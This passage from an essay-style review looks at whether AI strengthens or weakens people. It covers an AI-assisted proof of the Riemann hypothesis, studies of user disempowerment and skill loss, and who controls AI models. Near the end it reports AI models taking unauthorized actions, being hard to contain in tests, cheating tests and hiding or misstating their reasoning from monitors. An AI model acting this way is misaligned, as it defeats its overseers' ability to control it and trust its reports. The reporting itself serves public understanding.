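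By this account, Alpöge contributed a promising approach and the analogy that extended it to the full problem, and Claude contributed most of the ideas that completed the proof. His timeline covers less than six weeks, from OpenAI's announcement of a related result on 6 October to 16 November.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that current AI could not have found the proof alone and that Alpöge's extensive guidance was critical. Quanta Magazine is more cautious but agrees that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI. The mathematician Steven Strogatz described Alpöge and Claude as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

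Nobody has tested these judgements. Anthropic could do so by giving the same model the same published results and as much computing, with an operator who knows no number theory. This would be similar to the proposal to have a novice run an ordinary chess program against Edwards. Alpöge's part would look essential, at least for that model, if the model failed, and he would have saved time at most if it succeeded. Until someone runs such a test, the main evidence is the memory of Alpöge, who works for Anthropic.

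In earlier work on the same subject, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a new result about the zeta function, the function that the hypothesis describes. According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist validate them, which Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then did. People therefore contributed mainly at the end of that project, by checking and interpreting the work, whereas Alpöge's main contribution in November came near the beginning. This suggests that the human role varies with the difficulty of the problem, with AI solving alone what it can and experts helping it with problems just beyond its reach.

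If that is right, a field leaves the cyborg period one problem at a time, and a person's value depends on finding work that the current model can almost do. A mathematician who is indispensable for one problem in November may add nothing to a similar one once the next model is released.

Nobody has predicted well how soon that will happen. According to Mowshowitz, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected in July that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved in the 2040s, and shortly before the announcement they expected a proof around 2035. Claude had put the chance of a proof within a 40-day period at 0.05 per cent. Confident claims that mathematicians will remain necessary for decades, or will be superfluous by next year, deserve about as little trust as these forecasts.

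### When a computer can check the work

Extra code at the software firms had to wait for human reviewers, but in mathematics Lean removed most of that wait. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the proof had passed the checks of the organisations responsible for Lean by the day after the announcement, whereas checking an important proof normally takes months. Other mathematicians ran the code independently with several different checking programs. They also had to confirm that the code stated the real Riemann hypothesis and did not exploit a loophole in the software.

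Checking that the statement is right takes a tiny fraction of the work of reading 17 million lines, but the whole result depends on it. Most software has no such statement. An automatic test can detect that a booking page crashes, but it would be very hard to write a short formal statement of everything the page should do, so somebody has to look at the page.

People can confirm that a proof is correct without understanding it. Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read, but according to Romero it ran to more than 250,000 pages of what Alpöge himself called slop. At 50 pages a day, reading it would take almost 14 years. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

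Some mathematicians see this as the work that remains for people. Terence Tao, in a lecture that McBurnett also quotes, called for less emphasis on being the first to prove something and more on what he calls proof digestion, including explaining, refereeing and publishing results. He especially values finding the right proof of a theorem rather than just the first one. Yates likewise thinks producing mathematics may stop being a significant bottleneck. Narayanan had predicted new jobs of this kind.

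De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, where they maintain that an argument counts as a proof only if people can share it, follow it and gain insight from it. They conclude that AI's recent results don't threaten mathematics. Their definition captures much of what mathematicians value, but it doesn't make mathematicians' jobs safe, because an AI that explained its proofs clearly would satisfy it. People would still have to understand the proofs themselves, but they might learn to do so from a machine as readily as from a colleague.

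Responsibility may be harder to hand over. David Holmes, who helped write a declaration on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed, told Quanta Magazine that an author has traditionally been the person who had the idea, wrote the text, could answer questions about it and would be embarrassed by a mistake. He doesn't think a language model can fill all of these roles. Hexagon, a new online archive for mathematics papers, requires a person to take responsibility for each paper and disclose how much of it they understand. Rules like these keep people in the process, much as licensing rules keep human lawyers in court, but they don't give anyone more influence over what AI discovers.

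How far the lesson of mathematics applies to other work depends on how much of that work a computer can check. Marcus emphasises that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds or even thousands of people built over several years. Nothing similar exists for medicine or business, and he expects slower progress there. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, draws the more alarming conclusion that the methods should carry over to anything with a definite test, including making AI better at improving AI.

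Marcus and Yudkowsky agree that AI advances fastest where a machine can grade the result, but they disagree about how much important work is like that. Software engineering is partly like that, since writing code that passes a test has become much easier, but judging whether a change is a good idea still takes a reviewer hours. If AI research is mostly work that a machine can grade, people could be displaced from it almost as quickly as from mathematics, and the resulting AI systems might then get better at work that machines can't yet grade.

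Fortnow expects mathematicians to realise they have reached Math AGI only once they are well past it, so even they may not notice when they stop contributing. He also doubts that mathematics will survive the way chess has. People enjoy watching two chess players who would both lose to a computer, but he doesn't think they would watch mathematicians in the same position.

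## Whether people who use AI keep their own judgement and skills

Like Fortnow's mathematicians, people who let AI make their decisions may be slow to notice what they have lost, so asking them whether AI has made them more powerful is a weak test. Researchers can get better evidence by studying what people write to AI models and testing what they can still do without AI.

### What people hand over

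In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three co-authors published *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also co-written the paper on gradual disempowerment.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Suppose she is deciding whether to oppose a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into putting jobs before wildlife against her own values. Or it might draft an objection that misstates her view, which she sends because she is busy.

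In the last case she could still have written her own letter, but the definition depends on what happened, not on what she could have done. For the same reason, losing a skill isn't disempowering in itself. Someone who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars isn't disempowered, because she doesn't need that skill to see the world accurately or act on her values.

A transcript rarely reveals what a user truly values, so the researchers mainly graded the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare this potential to the power a doctor has over a patient. The doctor controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about the illness, so there is always a potential for harm, but whether harm occurs depends on whether the doctor serves the patient's interests.

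One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgements, occasionally asking for the AI's opinion counts as mild, asking it whether one is a good person counts as moderate, and trusting only its ethical guidance counts as severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and severe potential for distorted actions were rarer, though each appeared more than once in 10,000 conversations. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with a severe potential for distorted beliefs.

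About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. When beliefs were at risk, the AI had often agreed emphatically with what the user already suspected, for example that colleagues were spying on them, and the user had built on that agreement. The AI had seldom invented anything. When actions were at risk, people typically asked what to say to a partner, accepted the AI's wording and came back for the next message.

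The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, and found evidence that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. Some people who had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot, and someone who still holds a false belief has no reason to report it.

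Grading errors could have inflated the figure of 0.076 per cent for severe cases. The grading model's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95 per cent of the time, but an error of one level can still turn a moderate case into a severe one. If the model wrongly graded one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would account for about two thirds of the 0.076 per cent. The finding that severe cases are rare is therefore more reliable than the exact figure.

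### Why users like it

To study the trend, the researchers graded over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The proportion with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal conversations can't fully explain the increase.

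The increase began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it happened over months, and the people who leave ratings may have changed. If newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, for example, fewer users will leave a rating to complain about one, and troubled personal conversations will make up more of the sample. The data can't show whether people in general were giving up more of their judgement.

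Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them, and to conversations in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Their ratings fell well below average only when they had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it.

These ratings suggest that the market pressure Zuckerberg relies on to keep agents loyal works against harm people notice, like a message they regret sending, but not against a false belief they are glad to have confirmed.

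User ratings can also influence training. Developers often use a *preference model*, which predicts which answers people will prefer. The researchers tested one on 360 invented conversations designed to lead an AI to take over the user's judgement. Choosing the answers the model scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common. On this evidence, this kind of training doesn't correct the problem, though it may not cause it either.

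The paper connects these private conversations to gradual disempowerment through competition. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people who work without AI. Suppose a newspaper editor lets an AI choose which opinions to print, and her newspaper comes out faster and cheaper than its rivals. It may win readers even though its opinions no longer reflect her values or anyone else's. If this happened in enough firms, a growing share of important work would stop reflecting what people value, even though people still held the jobs.

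Nobody has shown that this is happening. The rates were highest in conversations about private life, where there is little competition of this kind. They were among the lowest in software development, where firms compete hard to use AI. Those low rates are partly due to the definition, which covers only decisions that involve the user's values.

### When users ask a chatbot to decide

Whether people keep their own judgement depends partly on how a model responds when they try to hand that judgement over. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 25 models with 3,000 invented messages. A second AI model graded the replies, starting at ten points and subtracting some for each fault. For instance, a model lost seven points if it gave a student the answer to a statistics problem when the student had asked for help working it out without being told the answer.

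| Behaviour | What the user's message contains | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A request that lacks essential information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | A choice that turns on an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | A paragraph of facts, one of them false | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | A plea for the AI to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
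| Encourage learning | A request for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | A proposal that the AI become, say, a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

When users asked a model to make a major decision for them, the typical model hesitated but still recommended something. Anthropic's models were the best at leaving the decision to the user, averaging 59.5 per cent, and xAI's were the worst, at 17.8 per cent. But Anthropic's models did worst at respecting unusual values, scoring 25.1 per cent against 52.0 per cent for xAI's. Perhaps a model that readily pushes back does so both when a user is giving up too much control and when she just wants something unusual.

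More capable models didn't consistently do better. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent on social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent. But the newest models in the test (GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus) asked clarifying questions far more often than most older ones. Those models are now more than a year old, so these 2025 scores may not apply to current chatbots.

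The test also depends on a disputed idea of what helps people. The 468 people who graded some of the replies agreed with one another less than the AI grader agreed with their average. Someone who understands her options and wants a quick recommendation may reasonably prefer a model that scores badly. The users were imaginary, so the test measures how models behave but doesn't show whether anyone's judgement suffers.

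### People who feel stronger

Many heavy users of AI feel that it has strengthened them. In a survey launched in April 2026, Anthropic matched the answers of about 9,700 Claude users with samples of their sessions. It found that 68 per cent felt they learned more with AI and 57 per cent felt it had made their skills more valuable. Those who most often handed over whole tasks were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security, chances of finding a new job, autonomy, human contact and sense of meaning at work. They were also about as likely as everyone else to say they were learning more.

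People who delegate most of their work to AI tend not to feel replaceable, and they may be right if they gain the most from it. But enthusiasm for AI could also explain both their optimism and their delegation. When Anthropic controlled for how long people had used Claude, the result barely changed, though length of use is only a rough measure of enthusiasm.

The sample is a bigger problem, because it left out people who had stopped using Claude or used it rarely. Suppose 1,000 people try an AI model and it helps half of them. If 450 of those it helped keep using it, but only 100 of the others do, a survey of the remaining 550 will show that it helped 82 per cent. The respondents were also unusual in that about 30 per cent worked in computing or mathematics and only 12 per cent were women.

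Even a perfectly representative survey couldn't show how much people had learned. A clear explanation can leave a reader confident that she could solve the next problem alone, but she only finds out if she can when she tries. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged even their own speed, which is easier to observe than learning. Anthropic acknowledges that skills can erode while people report learning more.

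Respondents were less optimistic about junior colleagues than about themselves. Only 10 per cent thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60 per cent.

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, whom researchers visited in 2025. Nearly all of them used chatbots daily. The most common response was that AI had made them more able to shape their own lives. Google, which makes one of the chatbots, funded the study.

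This feeling kept them using AI even after serious failures. One business owner relied on a chatbot that repeatedly promised to finish a presentation for investors, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She had to make it herself, but she didn't consider giving up AI, which she credited with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

People with unstable lives reported the largest gains. One woman, who had several jobs and little support from family or friends, called her chatbot her "big sister" and credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. If her account is right, she gained much more power over her own life. But *Who's in Charge?* found the most risk on the topic of relationships. The chatbot may have helped her see her situation clearly, or it may have judged a partner it knew only from her description. She could feel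 equally strong either way, so we can't tell from an interview which happened.

Some participants worried about this themselves. One man noticed himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and told himself he was "getting dumb". Few felt more able to influence institutions or the direction of AI. Beacock and colleagues conclude that feeling more capable may not bring lasting skills or real influence, and that researchers need to measure each separately.

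### What students learn from AI tutors

Education offers the best evidence on skills, because teachers already test what students can do. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 gave students access to AI tutors in very different ways.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. Teachers planned lessons around Gemini, had pupils work with it in pairs and then led a class discussion. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools who practised remedial maths on the Khan Academy website, where an AI tutor called Khanmigo would give hints but not answers. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates at a US university, some of whom had an AI tutor built into their course.

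The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. A gain of 0.26 moves a student from the middle of the class to above 60 per cent of it.

| Trial | How students met the AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, eight weeks of lessons | In lessons that teachers planned and led | +0.26 on maths tests |
| Tennessee, two school years | As optional help during compulsory practice | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on maths tests |
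| US university | As a tutor that came with the course | −0.37 on final grades, comparing sections of the same course |

The estimated gain in Sierra Leone was large, but plausible values range from 0.03 to 0.49. The lessons also brought tablets or computers and a new format into the classroom, so the gain can't all be attributed to Gemini. Pupils who were already good at maths benefited most. By Google's estimates, a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while a pupil one standard deviation below gained only about 0.06. Access to the same tutor may therefore widen the gap between stronger and weaker pupils.

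In Tennessee the AI tutor, Khanmigo, probably contributed little, since pupils hardly used it. The median pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Earlier research would predict about the same gains from the same website without an AI tutor. Even so, the whole programme cost about $15 per pupil per year, whereas intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars.

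At the US university, students with the tutor were much less active on the course website, by 0.90 standard deviations. They may have asked the tutor for answers instead of doing the exercises, though some may have used it to look up what they used to find on the website. The estimated loss in grades was greater among students whose parents hadn't been to university. The evidence for a loss is weaker when the researchers include all courses, where the estimate is −0.29 and not statistically significant by the usual standard.

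Using AI doesn't always harm university students' learning. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), AI tools that lecturers designed for their own classes raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations in exams mostly taken on paper under supervision. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an American graduate admissions test.

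Students' work can look better when they use AI even if they haven't learned more. In a course on mathematical proofs, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) compared students who got an AI chatbot early with others who got it later. Early access raised homework scores by about 2.6 points but made no significant difference to scores on an exam taken without AI.

Students have tended to gain when the lesson or the tool made them do the reasoning, and to gain nothing or lose when the AI could do it for them. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse in an exam without it. Students whose version only gave guidance avoided this harm. In Sierra Leone, too, 76 per cent of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions and only 2 per cent gave direct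 solutions. The results from Tennessee show that a tool designed to guide students still achieves little if they don't use it.

### Skills at work

There is less evidence about workers, because employers rarely give exams. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin gave some of 52 novice software engineers an AI model. Those who had it weren't significantly faster. Afterwards they understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used the AI passively. In a larger trial with almost 1,000 management consultants, AI helped people complete unfamiliar data science tasks, but they could answer fewer technical questions about the skills involved and were worse at recognising the AI's limitations.

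Both experiments concern skills that people were still learning. The best-known evidence that experts lose skills they already have comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in examinations done without AI, experienced doctors found growths 28.4 per cent of the time before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4 per cent of the time afterwards. This drop is a reason to run a proper trial, but it doesn't prove that AI made the doctors worse. The study wasn't randomised and covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the doctors' detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly.

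Aviation has a longer record of how automation affects people's skills. Automation has left pilots' manual skills largely intact, but has weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Those are the skills a person needs to supervise AI. An engineer who forgets how to write a particular command can rely on AI for it, as a traveller relies on GPS, but an engineer who can no longer read code can't tell whether an agent's work is any good.

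Most engineers who review AI-written code today learned their trade before AI agents existed. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that records of AI use show experts applying skills they already have, but not whether beginners are acquiring those skills. A firm could therefore appear to be doing well for years while the supply of people able to check its AI shrank. Fan proposes linking consenting users' AI records to their results on tests taken without AI, and randomly assigning whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback.

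## Whether wide access to AI gives people power over it

Someone can keep all her skills and judgement and still have no say over the AI she uses, because somebody else runs it. The balance of power that Zuckerberg hopes for may therefore depend on who owns an agent, who can change it and whether its user can leave, as well as on who can use it.

A café owner might use an AI agent to order supplies, answer customers and keep the accounts. She could rent the agent from a company or build it on an *open-weight model*. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run or modify a copy.

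| What she has | Can she change how the agent works? | Can the developer take it away? |
|---|---|---|
| An account with the developer | Only through the settings it offers | Yes |
| An account, plus shares in the developer | Only through the settings, unless she can outvote the other shareholders | Yes |
| An open-weight model on rented computers | Yes | No, but the computers' owner can stop renting them to her |
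| An open-weight model on her own computer | Yes | No |

On an ordinary day the agent might do the same work for her in every row, but the rows differ when the developer's interests conflict with hers. Shares would hardly help her in a conflict with Meta, which Zuckerberg describes in the Meta essay as "founder-controlled".

### A company town

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decades that AI should be widely distributed, shares Zuckerberg's aim. But in a reply published on the same day as the essay, he objected that balancing power among a system's users does not balance power over the system itself. If everyone's superintelligence runs on Meta's infrastructure under Meta's licences, Meta keeps that power and distributes only access. According to the editor Jim Shimabukuro, who surveyed the day's reactions, Goertzel compared this to "home ownership in a company town".

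For example, two candidates for mayor might disagree about a tax break for a Meta data centre, and both might use Meta's agent to write their speeches. If an update made the agent slightly worse at arguing against tax breaks, the candidates would still have equally skilled help, but the town would hear a weaker case against Meta. Zuckerberg's thought experiment about lawyers compares the two clients with each other but leaves out the company that supplies both lawyers.

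Goertzel also pointed out that Zuckerberg's plan makes exceptions to "everyone" by supporting export controls and giving American defence and intelligence agencies privileged access. He complained that Zuckerberg wrote almost nothing about how developers would build a superintelligence's values.

Zuckerberg's best reply is that developers compete, so a candidate who distrusted Meta's agent could use another. The option to switch protects even users who never take it, but how much depends on what they would lose by switching. If Meta's agent is worth $100 a month to the café owner, and the best alternative is worth $70 after accounting for the trouble of moving her records, Meta can take up to $30 a month from her through higher prices or worse service before she has a reason to leave. If the alternative were worth only $40, Meta could take up to $60.

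In a reply from Southeast Asia for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt recall that in 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidised Facebook access in developing countries by saying that everyone deserved tools and information. UN investigators later documented Facebook's role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar, and the platform amplified disinformation around the 2022 Philippine elections.

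Trajano and Luyt argue that a platform lets harms grow when it expands quickly with poor moderation, but they don't claim that cheap access caused these harms. People in both countries could post whatever they liked, but they had little influence over how Facebook ranked posts or which ones it removed.

They also expect that Meta could gain power by giving more power to its users. An agent might make each user more capable while making Meta the intermediary through which people, and even governments, reach superintelligence. Users would then have more power in absolute terms but less relative to Meta.

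Access also depends on data centres, reliable electricity, fast connections and digital skills, which Meta can't supply with an app and which vary widely across the region. American and Chinese controls on chips are also changing who can get the hardware. Trajano and Luyt add that a widely available model may still reflect the languages and priorities of the countries that built it. They point to SEA-LION, a family of models that Singapore developed around Southeast Asian languages. A country with its own model would have an alternative if Meta's terms got worse, although Trajano and Luyt don't compare SEA-LION's abilities with those of the best models.

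### The terms Meta offers

Zuckerberg promises that the auction for compute beyond Meta's free version will give everyone the lowest possible price and will direct capacity to whatever people collectively value most.

An auction could keep both promises and still leave out the people who need computing most. Suppose Meta has two hours of computing to sell tonight and three customers want one each. A hedge fund would pay up to $500, a law firm $200, and a mother researching her son's rare illness $50, which is all she can spare. The lowest price that leaves only two buyers is just over $50, so the fund and the firm get their hours cheaply and the mother gets none. The hours go to the most valuable uses only if value is measured by what people are able to pay.

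She would still have the free version, but Meta decides how good it is. Meta could have sold each hour of computing it gives away, so the free version becomes more expensive to provide as demand for computing rises.

Meta might recover the cost through advertising, its main business. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* warns that the public shouldn't trust a personal assistant that advertisers can pay to steer people towards their products. Bias in an agent is harder to notice than a banner advertisement. If the café owner's agent orders from the second-best coffee supplier because the supplier paid for it, nothing about the delivery tells her about the payment.

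Zuckerberg promises a fully private mode in which even Meta can't see a user's information. That goes far beyond what Meta AI offers now, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). He compares it to WhatsApp's encryption, but the technical problem is harder because an agent has to work on the contents of messages, while WhatsApp only has to carry them.

If Meta succeeds, the café owner will be safer from snooping and from any government that demands her records, but she won't gain control over how the agent behaves. Privacy could make a biased agent harder to expose, since outsiders would have to rely on users to share their records. Privacy also conflicts with Zuckerberg's request that laboratories help the police identify people who misuse their systems.

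Open-weight models would give people the most independence, because Meta can't withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded. Meta invested heavily in its open Llama models from 2023 but changed course after they disappointed Silicon Valley, according to Griffin and Wagner's *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (2026). In his 2025 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source" (PC Gamer, *Artificial superintelligence is now in sight according to Mark Zuckerberg*).

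On the day the 2026 essay came out, Meta released two open models, Muse Spark 1.2 and the smaller Muse Glimmer, which runs on a personal computer. But Zuckerberg promises only to release "some" models, so a person who relies on them owns a copy of today's model but has no right to the next one.

The value of that copy depends on how far it trails the best models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as writing in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this lead is a rough guide to what people lose by leaving the American companies. Last year's model is probably good enough to do a café's accounts, but it may not be good enough to defend a bank against hackers who have this year's.

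The gap could also grow. Developers of open models can catch up through *distillation*, training a model on another model's answers. Zuckerberg wants the law to protect this practice, and Platformer notes that it would let Meta benefit from its rivals' innovations. But nobody can distil a model they can't query, so a laboratory that keeps its best model private also prevents others from using it to improve open models.

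### How users lost control of earlier software

Other programs were promoted as acting for their users before AI agents were. *Agentic AI: User Empowerment or Foreclosure?* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026), a University of Michigan paper, compares four kinds of these older programs and examines who determined what they could do at all. It defines user empowerment as people's capacity to influence how an agent acts, in line with their own interests.

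| Technology | What users gained | Who came to decide how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Ad blockers | Fewer advertisements | Google for its Chrome browser; users and volunteers on Firefox |
| Recommender systems | Suggestions based on their behaviour | The platforms, from the beginning |
| Robo-advisers, which invest savings automatically | Cheap, diversified portfolios | Financial firms, within regulators' rules |
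| Spam filters | Much less spam | Large email providers and a members-only industry forum |

Ad blockers provide the clearest evidence. Volunteers kept a public list of rules for recognising advertisements, and anyone who disagreed with it could copy it and maintain a different version. In 2019 Google announced new restrictions on Chrome extensions, small programs that people add to the browser. Extensions could previously inspect and cancel any request for content as it happened. Under the new restrictions, they had to give Chrome a limited number of filters in advance, and Chrome would apply them.

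Google didn't ban any ad blocker, and it gave security and speed as its reasons for the change. Those reasons had some merit, since about 90 per cent of the rules for blocking content on the main volunteer list went unused in typical browsing, and mistakes could persist for weeks or months. But Google is also the largest seller of the advertising at stake. Firefox kept the old system, and the popular blocker uBlock Origin still works fully there. The same volunteers, with the same lists, therefore had different power in different browsers, which is good evidence that control of the browser was decisive.

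In the 1990s, volunteers fought spam by publishing lists of abusive senders, and people argued in public about who belonged on them. Spammers then began to send from huge networks of hijacked home computers, and the best defence became machine learning on data that only large email providers had. Inboxes improved greatly, but small senders can no longer find out why their messages don't arrive, and they have no public place to object.

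Gamba and colleagues conclude that individuals can get better results from a system even as people collectively lose power to challenge it. They acknowledge that the history of spam doesn't show whether better filtering required the loss of public control. The email providers may simply have had better filters.

They identify three conditions for people to keep challenging a system together. Outsiders must be able to observe what it does, they must have infrastructure that the company doesn't control, and there must be a formal way to contest decisions. Recommender systems never met any of these conditions. Robo-advisers came closest to meeting the third, because American and European law already required financial advisers to consider their clients' interests.

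Even that protection had limits. Audits found that some questions in the advisers' risk questionnaires had no effect on the result. On one platform, investors who had previously held only shares tended to stay at the default of 50 per cent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed applying rules on conflicts of interest to the algorithms themselves, but withdrew the proposal in 2025 after the industry opposed it.

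Gamba and colleagues think the important decisions about AI agents are being made in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others adopted it within months. The standard covers what counts as a tool an agent may use and what data the agent may pass on. If it left out something the café owner wanted, such as a way to compare suppliers' prices automatically, even an agent that acted only in her interest might be unable to do it for her.

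In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to a new body, the Agentic AI Foundation. Anyone can propose changes and read the technical discussions, but a board of large paying members, including Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, decides the budget, strategic investments and membership criteria. Organisations that represent users have no formal standing and cannot appeal. Other standards bodies do more for users. The Internet Architecture Board, for instance, directs that decisions about protocols should favour end users when interests conflict.

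This shows that users lack a vote, but it doesn't show that the companies have used their votes against users. The board's listed powers cover money and membership, not writing the standard. People can also still run their own software with the protocol, as Firefox users can still run uBlock Origin. Four cases from the United States and Europe are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that users should ask for a formal role now, because people in these cases found it very hard to regain control once they had lost it.

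### Models the public can't use

Users can't bargain over a model that nobody will sell them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models to selected partners first and slowing or pausing some training and releases. That month, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but Yank-Jacobs (2026) remarks in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom* that Zuckerberg was conspicuously absent.

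On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve alignment and protect the weights from theft. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. In the announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

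Six days earlier, Axios had reported that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some want to keep future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

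The safety reason for holding models back is that nobody knows how to control the strongest ones reliably. Sources told Mills that these models are difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests. Training that rewards a model for passing tests can also teach it to cheat. Developers used to catch some of this cheating by reading the reasoning a model wrote before acting, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a misleading version. Releasing such a model to a billion people would give it many more chances to do harm. Open models give users more independence because nobody can recall copies of published weights, but this also means that nobody could withdraw a dangerous model.

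The worry about concentration is that a few companies will have abilities that nobody else can match or examine. Zuckerberg calls laboratories that keep their models for themselves the "most dangerous scenario". Access to private models is already valuable. Levent Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a university mathematician with the same expertise and the same idea could not have bought the same help at any price. A company could also reserve its private models for designing its own products, finding flaws in a rival's software or building the next model. Everyone else would have weaker tools when negotiating with it or trying to regulate it.

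Keeping models private mainly prevents misuse by customers and doesn't fully solve the safety problem. Unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

It can also be hard to tell a careful delay from hoarding. In September, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote on X that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security. During those months Meta, too, had a powerful model that the public couldn't use. He would presumably answer that Meta always meant to release it, but outsiders can't check a company's intentions.

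In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning it. A shared slowdown would tend to keep the leader ahead, even if its motives were good.

People could have some power over a model without having access to it. Airline passengers can't modify an aircraft, but a regulator can ground it. Amodei proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, evaluators with employee-like access inside the companies, and a government power to block models whose safety hasn't kept up with their abilities. The evaluators could tell the public what a company is hiding, and the government could respond by blocking the model.

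Zuckerberg counts on the courts, as well as pressure from customers, to keep laboratories careful, since companies may have to pay for the harm their models cause. But a model kept private has no customers who could leave, and a lawsuit usually comes after the damage. Amodei wants to keep companies liable but thinks liability alone is not enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it is not enough, but considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate for a company that is itself racing towards superintelligence.

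### When the AI improves itself

Zuckerberg concedes that self-improving AI could cause a balance of power to fail. A laboratory that doesn't give such a system substantial compute will fall behind the others. But the system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt, and then a small part of the world's compute could produce more intelligence than all the rest.

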